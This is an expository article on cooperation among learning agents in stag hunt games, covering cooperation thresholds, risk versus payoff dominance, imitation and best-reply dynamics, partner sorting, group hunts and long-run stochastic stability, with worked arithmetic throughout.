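# Cooperation among learning AI agents in stag hunts and similar coordination games

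## The stag hunt and what it means for learners to converge on cooperation

A stag hunt is a game in which two or more players do best if they all cooperate, while a player who cooperates alone does worst. Each player also has a safe action that yields less than joint cooperation, and once everybody takes it, nobody gains by being the only one to switch. Many joint undertakings have this structure. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) mentions team production, where one worker's effort is wasted unless enough others work too, and the choice between living off one's own produce and taking it to a market where nobody else may turn up.

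Learning agents, including AI systems, can end up at either outcome. Which one they reach depends on how they learn, what they do at first, how often they make mistakes, what payoff they treat as good enough, how they weigh risk, and what they can find out about each other's programs before acting.

### Rousseau's hunters and the payoff table

The name comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A party of men wants to take a deer, and each of them knows that he must keep to his post. But if a hare passes within reach of one man he will go after it, and once he has it he will hardly mind that his companions have lost their deer. The story leaves open what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, as Skyrms (2004) observes in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, so the modern game needs a table. Each entry is the payoff to the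 agent that chooses the row:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | a | b |
| **Hunt hare** | c | d |

The table describes a stag hunt if a > c ≥ d > b. Each hunter then does best by matching the other's choice, and both get more if they both hunt stag than if they both hunt hare. Skyrms sets a = 4, b = 0 and c = d = 3, so two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. He also allows a variant in which a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunts stag, because the two aren't competing for hare.

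A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. The game with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 3 has two equilibria in which nobody randomizes, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A hunter who switches alone falls from 4 to 3 in the first and from 3 to 0 in the second.

How sure must a hunter be of its partner before stag is worth the risk? Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag, or the share of stag hunters in a group from which partners come at random. Hunting stag pays pa + (1 − p)b on average and hunting hare pays pc + (1 − p)d. Stag pays more when p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b), which rearranges to

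p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The right-hand side is the cooperation threshold. With Skyrms's payoffs it is 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75, which is also the figure he gives. At exactly 0.75, both actions have an expected payoff of 3, so there is a third equilibrium in which each hunter picks stag with probability 0.75. This equilibrium is unstable because any increase in the share of stag hunters makes stag the better action for everyone.

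The threshold varies a good deal among games called stag hunts. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* uses payoffs of a = 3, b = −2, c = 1 and d = 0, which give a threshold of 0.5 (own arithmetic). Another table from work on learning agents, with 4, 0, 3 and 1, also gives 0.5. Agents in those games need much less confidence in each other than Skyrms's hunters do, so agents that learn to cooperate there may not learn to cooperate in his game.

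### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and maximin

Both equilibria are stable, so the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), proposed two criteria for choosing between them. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other. Here all stag is payoff-dominant, because it gives each player 4 and all hare gives each player 3. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 3, so all hare is risk-dominant.

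An equivalent test for two players is to find what each would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Here the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare (own arithmetic), so hare is risk-dominant.

The criteria conflict because they depend on different entries of the table. Payoff dominance compares only a with d. Risk dominance compares a − c with d − b, so it also depends on b, the payoff of a lone stag hunter. If a lone stag hunter lost 100 instead of getting 0, all stag would still be payoff-dominant, but the cooperation threshold would rise from 0.75 to about 0.99 (own arithmetic).

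A maximin player, who picks the action whose worst possible payoff is highest, also hunts hare here, because the worst result of hare is 3 and the worst result of stag is 0. But maximin and risk dominance can favor different actions. If a hare is worth 1 instead of 3, the maximin action is still hare, but against a partner equally likely to hunt either, stag averages 2 and hare 1, so all stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant (own arithmetic). Risk dominance doesn't depend on an agent's attitude to risk, because it compares plain averages, as an agent indifferent to risk would.

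Where the two criteria disagree, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, which selects stag. Van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for this was questionable. The usual defence is that players would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, and because they know this, they can choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming collective rationality instead of deriving it from individual decisions. They ask whether the reader would take a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger takes a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both taking the bet is the better equilibrium, but taking it makes sense only for someone more than 90 percent sure that the stranger will too (own arithmetic). Harsanyi later gave up the priority of payoff dominance. His replacement theory, set out in *A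 new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy and estimates from this how probable each equilibrium is.

van Damme and Carlsson also describe a way to derive the risk-dominant choice. Let a share of the stag be worth 1, and let each of two hunters see the value of a hare only with a small error. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 hunts hare regardless. One whose estimate is just under 1 has to reckon that the other's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so the other will hunt stag with a chance of at most one half, and hare is again the better choice. The same step then applies to slightly lower estimates, and it repeats until a hare is worth only half a share of the stag. A matching argument starts from hares worth less than nothing and works upwards. In Skyrms's game a hare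 is worth three quarters of a share, so both hunters take hare, however small the errors are.

This result depends on the kind of uncertainty. Van Damme and Carlsson find that if each hunter instead occasionally comes across an unusually good hare, independently of the others, cooperation can survive as an equilibrium when such encounters are rare enough. The selection theories also stop agreeing when there are more than two players. If three hunters must all take part for the hunt to succeed, hare becomes risk-dominant once it is worth more than about 0.38 of a share (own calculation from their formula), while under the argument from small errors the switch comes at one third.

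### Fear without temptation

Researchers often use two other games to model the problem of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome occurs when neither does.

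What separates the three games is which motives for defecting they contain. One is the temptation to exploit a partner who cooperates, which adds c − a to the payoff. The other is the fear of being let down, which costs a lone cooperator d − b compared with joint defection. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed and fear by these two differences, as features of the payoffs and without any claim about emotions. With typical payoffs for the other two games, they come out as follows (own arithmetic):

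| Game | a, b, c, d | Temptation, c − a | Fear, d − b | Cooperating pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| Chicken | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1 | −1 | the partner cooperates with probability below 0.5 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 0, 3, 3 | −1 | 3 | the partner cooperates with probability above 0.75 |

A negative entry means the motive is absent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives up some reward even when it is certain its partner will cooperate, whereas a stag hunter that is confident enough of its partner is taking the action with the highest expected reward. Learners in a stag hunt can therefore cooperate without acquiring any concern for each other, but they need experience that makes the partner's cooperation probable, and hunting hare never provides it.

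The Prisoner's Dilemma can turn into a stag hunt when the same players meet repeatedly. Skyrms gives an example in which each player earns 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the partner 0. After each round, the chance of another is 0.6. He allows only two strategies, which are to always defect or to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators earn an expected total of 5 each, and two constant defectors earn 2.5 each. When the two types meet, the cooperator earns 1.5 and the defector 4.5. This is a stag hunt in which conditional cooperation is the better choice only if the chance that the partner also plays it is above two thirds (own arithmetic). Repetition makes mutual cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee that players will reach it. With more strategies, the game would fit the stag hunt less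 neatly, so results on the stag hunt apply only in part to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Learning agents, in pairs and in populations

In the theories of equilibrium selection, players reason about each other's reasoning. Rousseau's hunters hardly thought of the next day, and van Damme and Carlsson concede that they assume far more rationality in their own argument than he did. Learning agents are often closer to Rousseau's hunters. In these games, an agent learns if its chance of hunting stag changes with what it experiences or observes, such as its own past payoffs, its partner's past actions or the success of others. It does not need to know the payoff table or even that it is playing a game. Its learning rule can be as simple as repeating actions that gave high payoffs, or as complex as the training of a neural network.

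In a fixed pair, the same two agents play each other repeatedly. If each gradually shifts towards the action that currently has the higher expected payoff, it moves towards stag only while its partner hunts stag with probability above 0.75. If both start above 0.75, they end at stag, and if both start below it, they end at hare. When one starts above and the other below, the first shifts towards hare while the second shifts towards stag, and the result depends on which moves faster. If every combination of starting probabilities is equally likely, 1/16 of them lead to stag for certain, 9/16 lead to hare, and the remaining 6/16 depend on the agents' speeds (own arithmetic).

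In a population, many agents meet in changing pairs. In the simplest models they meet at random, and the share of stag hunters describes the whole state. One agent's learning then has almost no effect on the partners it will meet next. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) compares selfish learners in stable pairs with selfish learners in passing encounters, in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and finds that moving to a population can reverse the direction of learning. It also finds that large populations could reach the best payoffs when agents had some freedom to choose partners. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reports a similar effect from a model he built with Robin Pemantle, in which agents learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters come to seek each other out, and if they do so quickly compared with how fast agents change their actions, the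 hare hunters slowly switch to stag by imitation.

### Three claims about convergence

"The agents converge on cooperation" can mean at least three things. The strongest is that every run ends at stag, wherever it starts. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017) reports a result of this kind for Experience-Weighted Attraction, a family of learning rules that includes reinforcement learning and best replies to the partner's past play as special cases. In coordination games, some settings of the rule reach only the efficient equilibrium. By contrast, *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* states that how agents learn makes no difference in the two-by-two game. Both can be right if the second statement covers only rules under which the action with the higher payoff always becomes more common. All such rules share the threshold of 0.75, and none of them can lead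 a population from a few stag hunters to many.

The weaker claim that most starting points lead to stag also fails in Skyrms's game. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends at that outcome. Under any rule of the kind just described, the basin of stag runs from 75 to 100 percent stag hunters, and the basin of hare, from 0 to 75 percent, is three times as large. But if a hare is worth only 1, the threshold drops to 25 percent, and three quarters of the starting points lead to stag. Even then, a population that starts with 10 percent stag hunters ends at hare, because hunting stag yields 0.4 on average and hunting hare yields 1 (own arithmetic).

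The size of a basin predicts behaviour only if starting points are spread evenly, and people's starting points don't seem to be. Skyrms cites experiments in which subjects chose stag most often in the first round. When the subjects met in random pairs, groups that began in the basin of stag almost always converged to stag, and groups that began in the basin of hare converged to hare. Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria predicts both results.

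The third claim is that the population spends most of its time at stag in the long run when agents keep making occasional mistakes, so that no outcome is final. Theorists call a state stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of the time as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In Skyrms's game, with small, independent mistakes and a large population, agents hunt hare almost all of the time. This is true even if everyone starts out hunting stag and would have continued forever without mistakes.

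A group can also spend most of the long run at stag when most starting points lead first to hare. Suppose there are 100 hunters with the same payoffs, each of whom replies to the previous round's mix but sometimes slips. Hunters who mean to hunt hare hunt stag by mistake one time in ten, and those who mean to hunt stag hunt hare by mistake one time in ten thousand. The group leaves hare only if about 75 hunters slip in the same round, and it leaves stag only if about 25 do. A given set of 75 all slip with probability 1 in 10⁷⁵, and a given set of 25 with probability 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. There are as many possible sets of 75 as of 25, so leaving stag is much less likely than leaving hare. The group therefore spends nearly all of its time at stag in the long run, although three quarters of the starting points lead first to hare. A group that starts with everyone hunting hare would wait more than 10⁵⁰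 rounds on average for the change to stag (own arithmetic).

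## Copying and best replies: how the starting mix decides the outcome

If agents never make mistakes, a population stays at whichever outcome it reaches first, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting mix. The effect of that mix depends on how agents learn. Some copy others who are doing better, while others form a belief about what their partners will do and choose the best reply to it. In the game with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 3, both kinds of learner have the same threshold, which is a 0.75 share of stag hunters. The two kinds behave differently when there is more than one kind of stag to hunt, and the threshold changes when partners don't meet at random or when a hunt needs more than two people.

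### Copying those who do better

Suppose a large population hunts in random pairs, and let x be the share of stag hunters. After the hunt, each agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. If the other agent did better, the first agent copies its action with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

A hare hunter has 3, so it copies only a stag hunter who has just earned 4. That is a difference of 1, and a stag hunter earns 4 with probability x. A stag hunter copies a hare hunter only after coming home with nothing, which happens with probability 1 − x, and then the difference is 3. Comparisons between the two kinds occur in proportion to x(1 − x) in each direction, so the share of stag hunters changes at the rate

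dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x − 3(1 − x)] = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

This is the replicator dynamics of the game. In general, each action's share of the population changes at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the action's payoff and the population average. Here stag pays 4x and the average is 4x² + 3(1 − x), which gives the same equation. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (Golman and Page, 2009) uses replicator dynamics as its model of cultural learning because several plausible imitation rules lead to it in large populations.

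The sign of 4x − 3 determines whether x rises or falls. The factor x(1 − x) determines much of the speed, and it is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 because agents can't copy an action that nobody takes.

A difference of ten percentage points in the starting share of stag hunters can send two populations to opposite outcomes. In a population that starts with 70 percent stag hunters, the share at first falls by 4.2 percentage points per unit of time. The decline then speeds up, because each hunter who gives up on stag makes stag worse for the rest. The share passes 50 percent after about 1.7 units and 10 percent after 3.0. In a population that starts at 80 percent, the share climbs to 90 percent after about 2.1 units and to 99 percent after 5.0 (own arithmetic; the length of a unit depends on how often agents compare payoffs).

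Stag's basin of attraction covers only a quarter of the possible starting shares, and even this may overstate its chances. If 100 agents each choose their first action by a fair coin toss, the population will start in that basin, with more than 75 agents choosing stag, only about once in eleven million tries (own arithmetic).

Agents that learn only from their own payoffs can behave in much the same way. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) studies policy gradient, a method in which an agent shifts its preferences among actions to raise its expected payoff against its current partner. The paper shows that the update to an agent's preferences has the same form as the replicator update to a population's shares. With two actions, the agent moves towards stag exactly when its partner's probability of hunting stag is above the threshold.

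They simulated 200,000 of these agents, with new random partners at every step and starting probabilities clustered around one half. In their game, a hare is worth 1 and a share of the stag is worth s, so the threshold is 1/s. The running game corresponds to s = 4/3. The whole population quickly converged on hare.

A second population, in which every agent used learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), converged on stag. A LOLA agent predicts its partner's next learning step and accounts for how its own behaviour will change that step. This lowers the starting threshold for reaching stag but does not remove it. If all agents start at exactly one half, LOLA takes them to stag when s is above about 1.7, while ordinary policy gradient needs s above 2. With payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3 and a learning rate of one, LOLA lowers the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.57, so a population that starts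 around one half would still end at hare (own calculation from Bouteiller and colleagues' formula). They also found that enough LOLA agents in a mixed population can lead the ordinary learners to stag too.

### Replying to beliefs

A belief-based learner records what its partners have done and treats the past frequency of stag as the chance of stag next time. In the running game, it hunts stag if that frequency is above 0.75. It needs to know the payoff table and what others do, but not how well they are doing, which is all an imitator needs to know.

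For a large population, Golman and Page use a simple version in which a small fraction of agents revise their choice at each moment, and all who revise switch to the current best reply. The share of stag hunters, x, then falls at the rate x when it is below 0.75 and grows at the rate 1 − x when it is above 0.75. The population that starts at 70 percent again ends up hunting hare, and the one that starts at 80 percent ends up hunting stag. Both move away from the threshold at once, whereas populations of imitators stay near it longer because the payoffs there are nearly equal.

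In a fixed pair, cooperation breaks down more easily when agents form beliefs from past play. Suppose each of two agents remembers ten rounds. Ann has seen her partner hunt stag in seven of them, and Bob has seen it in eight. Seven is too few for Ann to risk hunting stag, so she hunts hare, but eight is enough for Bob to hunt stag. After this round each has seen stag in 8 rounds out of 11, or 73 percent, which is too low for either to hunt stag, so both hunt hare from then on.

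Seeing Ann play hare once was enough to change Bob's mind, while Ann would have needed to see three more rounds of stag to change hers, because when a belief is near 0.75, seeing a hare lowers it three times as much as seeing a stag raises it. If the two starting beliefs are evenly spread and rest on equally long records, only about 1 in 12 starting points leads a fixed pair to stag. Among those with one agent above the threshold and the other below it, 1 in 18 does (own arithmetic, for long records).

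Golman and Page cite evidence that people follow each of these rules. A laboratory study by Cheung and Friedman found more support for belief-based learning than for replicator dynamics, but new practices often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which is the pattern that imitation produces. Models that combine the two rules often fit better than either alone.

### More than one kind of stag

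When agents can choose only stag or hare, the average payoff lies between the payoffs of the two actions, so the action that beats the average is also the best reply. Copying and best replies therefore have the same basins of attraction. Golman and Page studied games with several cooperative actions, each of which has a higher payoff when more agents take it, and a safe action whose payoff is the same whatever others do.

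Suppose hunters in the running game can now go after deer, boar or hare. A deer hunter earns 4 times the fraction of hunters who go after deer, a boar hunter earns 4 times the fraction who go after boar, and a hare hunter still earns 3. If 70 percent start by hunting deer, 15 percent boar and 15 percent hare, deer pays 2.8, boar 0.6 and hare 3, and the average payoff is 2.5.

Hare is the best reply, so belief-based learners switch to it and the deer hunt collapses. Among imitators, deer hunters earn more than the average, so their share rises. The share of hare hunters also rises, while the boar hunters disappear. Deer hunters pass 75 percent before the boar hunters are gone, and from then on deer is the best action (own arithmetic). A starting share of 70 percent deer hunters is therefore enough for imitators when half of the others hunt boar unsuccessfully, although it was too low when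 all the others hunted hare.

Golman and Page prove this in general. With two or more cooperative actions, copying leads to a given cooperative outcome from every starting point that best replies do, and from some others as well. They attribute the difference to greed, meaning that best-reply learners switch only to the single best action, so they don't take up a cooperative action that is doing fairly well until it becomes the best option.

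They then add actions that look cooperative but that others can exploit. In their example, a group keeps its animals together even though nobody can be trusted to guard them. Stealing the animals, a predatory action, earns more when there are more of these naive cooperators. Under best replies, agents often rush into stealing first. The numbers of naive and effective cooperators then fall together until stealing is no longer worthwhile, and by then there may be too few effective cooperators left to compete with the safe action. Under copying, effective cooperators can keep growing in number during this time if they earn more than average.

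As the benefit of effective cooperation grows without limit, copying leads to effective cooperation from almost every starting point, but if the gain from stealing grows even faster, best replies lead there from almost none. Golman and Page prove the copying result only when naive actions bring no benefit from numbers, and they attribute such an extreme contrast to how they set up the model. I think the weaker claim, that copying allows a promising start to survive, is the one worth keeping.

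Fewer starting mixes lead to cooperation when there are more ways to cooperate. Under best replies, a quarter of the starting mixes lead to cooperation when stag is the only cooperative option, an eighth when there are two options (deer and boar), and about a twentieth when there are three (own arithmetic). Golman and Page show that when the safe action is as attractive as hare is here, nearly all starting mixes lead to the safe outcome as the number of cooperative options grows, under both copying and best replies.

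### Who meets whom

So far partners have met at random. Suppose instead that an agent meets its own kind with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. A stag hunter then finds a stag-hunting partner with probability r + (1 − r)x, while a hare hunter still gets 3 whoever it meets. Stag pays more when 4[r + (1 − r)x] > 3, which rearranges to

x > (0.75 − r) / (1 − r).

With r = 0.5 the threshold is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so half of the starting points lead to stag, up from a quarter. The population that starts with 70 percent stag hunters only needs an r above 1/6 to end up at stag. Once r exceeds 0.75, stag hunters do better however few they are (own arithmetic).

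Agents can produce this kind of sorting by learning whom to hunt with. In *Network formation by reinforcement learning*, Pemantle and Skyrms modelled hunts by groups of three. A hare hunter always earns 3, while a stag hunter earns 4 if both companions also hunt stag and nothing otherwise. Each agent always hunts the same animal but repeatedly chooses two companions. Each payoff makes the agent more likely to choose those companions again, though older payoffs gradually count for less. A stag hunter who picks a hare hunter earns nothing, so that choice is never reinforced.

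In 1,000 trials with six hunters of each kind, past payoffs lost half their weight each round. A stag hunter's chance of visiting a hare hunter usually fell below half a percent within 25 rounds, and always within 50. When payoffs lost only a thousandth of their weight each round, 200 rounds were enough. Hare hunters separated from stag hunters less reliably, because a hare is worth 3 whoever the partner is. In 384 of the 1,000 trials where payoffs lost half their weight each round, at least one hare hunter was still visiting a stag hunter after 10,000 rounds.

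Sorting helps cooperation spread only if it happens before the stag hunters switch to hare. Skyrms and Pemantle's *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* introduced a model in which agents change both their partners and their actions, and *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives figures for it. When agents changed their actions at a rate of 1/100, the population usually ended with everyone hunting stag. At a rate of 1/10, 78 percent of simulations ended with everyone hunting hare. This fits the formula for r, because agents who reconsider early do so while partners are still nearly random and the threshold is close to 0.75.

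Changing partners can also help without any sorting, at least in repeated games. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* compares fixed and changing partners in encounters that last 10,000 rounds on average. An agent's strategy gives its chance of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. After an encounter, the agent adjusts its strategy slightly in the direction that would have earned it more against that partner.

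In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most fixed pairs of agents end up defecting. Populations with changing partners also move towards defection at first, but later recover and reach full cooperation. This happens because a few agents who return cooperation and punish defection survive the early decline, and agents who meet them learn that cooperating brings higher rewards.

For stag hunts, *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* reports the same success only when the players in a mismatched pair earn more on average than two hare hunters, or (b + c)/2 > d. A game with a = 5, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 2 meets this condition. A game with a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2 does not, and neither fixed nor changing partners reached the best payoff efficiently in it. The running game misses the condition by more, with a mismatched average of 1.5 against d = 3, so there is little reason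 to expect changing partners to make cooperation succeed there. The two test games also have different thresholds, 0.5 and about 0.67 (own arithmetic), so the comparison doesn't settle whether the payoff condition or the threshold matters.

### Larger hunting parties

Now let a hunt need n people, all of whom must go after the stag. If groups form at random, the other n − 1 members all hunt stag with probability xⁿ⁻¹, so stag pays more when 4xⁿ⁻¹ > 3, or

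x > 0.75^(1/(n − 1)).

To end at stag, a population must start with more than 75 percent of its members hunting stag if they hunt in pairs, about 87 percent in groups of three, and about 93 percent in groups of five. A population that starts at 80 percent therefore ends at stag in pairs but at hare in groups of three. In groups of five, only about 7 percent of evenly spread starting points lead to stag (own arithmetic).

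Many joint efforts can succeed without everyone. Suppose that groups still have five members and successful stag hunters still earn 4 each, but that the hunt can succeed with fewer of them. The thresholds are then as follows (own arithmetic):

| Stag hunters necessary, out of five | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.29 |

Allowing for even one absentee brings a group of five almost back to the threshold for a pair.

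In this table, those who stay out of the hunt get no share of the stag. The possible outcomes change when they can share the benefits without contributing. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) studied a model in which a group produces benefits once enough members take part, and produces more as participation rises above that minimum. The paper found that in an infinite population, defection can take over whatever the starting mix, the outcome can depend on that mix as in the two-person game, or cooperators and defectors can coexist.

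A small example shows how all three can arise. In a group of five, hunting lowers a player's payoff by 1. If at least three hunt, every member, including those who did not hunt, receives a fixed amount for each hunter. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* sets out the replicator equation for such games, which again multiplies x(1 − x) by the difference in average payoff. The number of hunters among the other four members follows a binomial distribution.

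If the amount is 0.4 per hunter, hunters always do worse on average than non-hunters, and hunting dies out. If it is 1.1, a population that starts with more than about 31 percent hunters ends up with everyone hunting. If it is 0.8, a population that starts above about 41 percent settles at about 82 percent hunters, and one that starts lower stops hunting. The share of hunters doesn't reach 100 percent in this case because a hunter who joins a group that already has three adds only 0.8 to its own payoff but loses 1 by hunting (own arithmetic).

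Pacheco and colleagues also found that the direction of change can reverse when the population is not much larger than the group. In the same example with 0.8 per hunter, if the whole population is a single group of five and three of them hunt, each hunter nets 1.4 and each of the others gets 2.4. An agent that copies success will therefore not hunt, and then the hunt fails for everyone. In a large population with the same 60 percent of hunters, copying would increase their number.

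In the group of five, best-reply learners who hunt would keep hunting, because dropping out would cut their payoff from 1.4 to 0. The two who stay at home would keep doing so, because joining the hunt would lower their payoff from 2.4 to 2.2 (own arithmetic). Here copying destroys cooperation that best replies would preserve, the reverse of what happened with deer and boar. Golman and Page's result therefore doesn't extend to hunts in which those who stay at home share the catch, and they don't claim that copying does better in every game.

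## Rare mistakes and which outcome lasts in the long run

The hunters in the previous section never made mistakes. Suppose instead that each occasionally does the opposite of what its rule prescribes. However rare these errors are, enough of them will eventually occur together to move the population across the threshold, so it keeps switching between the two outcomes forever. The long-run share of time it spends at stag depends on how quickly it leaves each outcome, not on where it started.

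In a group of ten hunters, each responds to the share of stag hunters in the previous round and errs one time in ten. When all of them mean to hunt stag, the group switches to hare if at least three err in the same round, which happens about once in 14 rounds. When all of them mean to hunt hare, the group switches to stag only if at least eight err, which happens about once in 2.7 million rounds. In the long run, the group therefore aims for stag in only about five rounds in a million. If the hunters err one time in a hundred, the switch to hare happens about once in 8,800 rounds and the switch to stag about once in 200 trillion, so the group aims for stag in about four rounds in 100 billion (own arithmetic). Rarer mistakes thus bring the group closer to always aiming for hare in the long run, but with no mistakes at all, the outcome would depend on what the hunters did at the start.

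### Counting errors

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) made this into a general argument with three premises.

The first is that agents move towards whatever currently does better. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, more agents adopt the action with the higher average payoff against the whole population. The simplest case is the best-reply rule of the previous section. Young shows that agents who reply to incomplete information about what others did in the past can learn to coordinate with very little rationality.

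The second premise is that in every period each agent errs with the same small probability ε, independently of the other agents and of what the population is doing. Game theorists call this rule best response with mutations. The third premise is that ε shrinks towards zero while the population stays the same size.

A change that takes k errors then has a probability roughly proportional to εᵏ. With 100 hunters in the running game, it takes about 75 errors to leave all hare and about 25 to leave all stag. The chance of leaving hare, divided by the chance of leaving stag, is therefore roughly proportional to ε⁵⁰. This ratio goes to zero as ε does, so the share of time spent at hare goes to one, and all hare is the only stochastically stable state. If agents revise one at a time, the errors can be spread over several rounds, but a hunter who has erred will usually correct itself at its next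 revision.

The count depends only on the threshold. Stag would become stochastically stable if the threshold fell below 0.5, which would require a share of the stag to be worth more than 6, twice the value of a hare (own arithmetic). In a two-action game this condition is the same as risk dominance, so a population of simple learners ends up at the outcome that Harsanyi and Selten's criterion selects for players who reason about each other.

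### When costly errors are rarer

Equal error rates are hard to believe if agents notice what an error costs them. A hunter who goes after stag when everyone else hunts hare loses 3, while one who goes after hare when everyone else hunts stag loses only 1. Under the other standard model of noise, logit choice, an agent picks an action that pays Δ more than the alternative with probability

e^(Δ/η) / (1 + e^(Δ/η)),

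where η is the amount of noise. With η = 0.2, a hunter surrounded by stag hunters errs about once in 150 choices, and one surrounded by hare hunters errs about once in three million (own arithmetic).

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes both models by giving each step a weight that measures how fast its probability shrinks as noise vanishes. A step that follows the best reply has weight 0. An error has weight 1 under best response with mutations, while under logit choice its weight is the payoff that the agent gives up. The stochastically stable outcome is the one that takes more total weight to leave.

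Among 100 hunters, the first to switch from hare to stag by mistake loses 3, the next loses 2.96, and so on until the loss reaches zero at 75 stag hunters, for a total of 114. In the other direction, the first hunter to switch from stag to hare loses 1, the next loses 0.96, and so on, for a total of 13. The total loss is again larger for leaving hare, by a ratio of about nine to one instead of three to one (own arithmetic).

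The two models give the same result here because the advantage of stag over hare, 4x − 3, is a straight line in the share of stag hunters x. The loss from an error shrinks to zero at the same rate as x approaches the threshold from either side, so the outcome that takes more errors to leave is also the one where the first error loses more payoff. This holds for every two-by-two coordination game if agents judge actions only by average payoff, but with other attitudes to risk the advantage is no longer a straight line and the threshold moves.

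### How long the long run lasts

If 100 hunters start out hunting stag and each errs one time in a hundred, the population would take nearly 10²⁷ rounds on average to switch to hare. At one round per second, this is more than a billion times the age of the universe. Ten hunters with the same error rate would take fewer than 9,000 rounds, and 100 hunters who err one time in ten would take about 77,000 (own arithmetic).

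Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, prove that long waits to leave an outcome are general when agents revise their strategies one at a time and the noise stays fixed. A large population that starts in an outcome's basin of attraction almost certainly comes close to that outcome, then stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with the population's size.

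The starting mix is therefore the right guide to the outcome when the number of rounds is fixed and the population grows without limit, while the error count is the right guide when the population is fixed and the number of rounds does. A group of 100 agents that starts above the threshold and runs for a million rounds, with an error rate of one in a hundred, belongs to the first case, so the prediction of hare is not useful for it.

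Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, raised this objection for large populations in which any two players are equally likely to meet. He also found that the long-run prediction is more plausible when players interact with only a few neighbours.

An example with the 100 hunters in a circle shows why. Each hunts with its two neighbours and takes the same action with both. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare averages 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it hunts hare. If everyone is hunting stag and two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake in the same round, hare hunting spreads by one hunter in each direction every round and fills the circle 49 rounds later. With an error rate of one in a hundred, some neighbouring pair errs together about once in 100 rounds, so the stag hunt lasts at most about 150 rounds on average, instead of 10²⁷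 (own arithmetic).

Agents reach the risk-dominant outcome sooner when they interact only with their neighbours. In this game that outcome is hunting hare, the worse one. In a circle of hare hunters, a block of stag hunters shrinks from both ends, because a hunter with one neighbour of each kind prefers hare. But if a hare is worth only 1, that hunter prefers stag, and stag spreads through the whole circle once two adjacent hunters choose it by mistake (own arithmetic).

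A population can also move in stages. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) shows that change is faster when it can happen through a series of small steps between intermediate steady states. Suppose the 100 hunters live in ten separate camps of ten. Each camp needs only three errors to give up stag, and it then stays at hare while the other camps carry on. With an error rate of one in a hundred, it takes about 26,000 rounds on average for all ten camps to have abandoned stag at least once (own arithmetic).

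More noise also shortens the wait. In *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, Kreindler and Young (2014) study how innovations spread when people respond to their neighbours' choices. They find that an innovation spreads fast in a network of any size or structure if the payoff gain is high enough and the responses are noisy enough.

In the running game, logit noise can quickly end the stag hunt. Suppose everyone in a very large population starts by hunting stag and revises each round by logit choice, with η at 0.3. At first, one hunter in 29 errs. But each error makes stag a little less attractive, which makes further errors more common. The share of stag hunters falls to 90 percent after five rounds, to 37 percent after ten, and to less than 1 percent after eleven. With a constant error rate of one in 29, the share would have stayed near 97 percent. Logit noise ends the stag hunt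 in a large population once η is above about 0.28, whereas a constant error rate would have to exceed one in four (own arithmetic).

### Error rates that depend on the outcome

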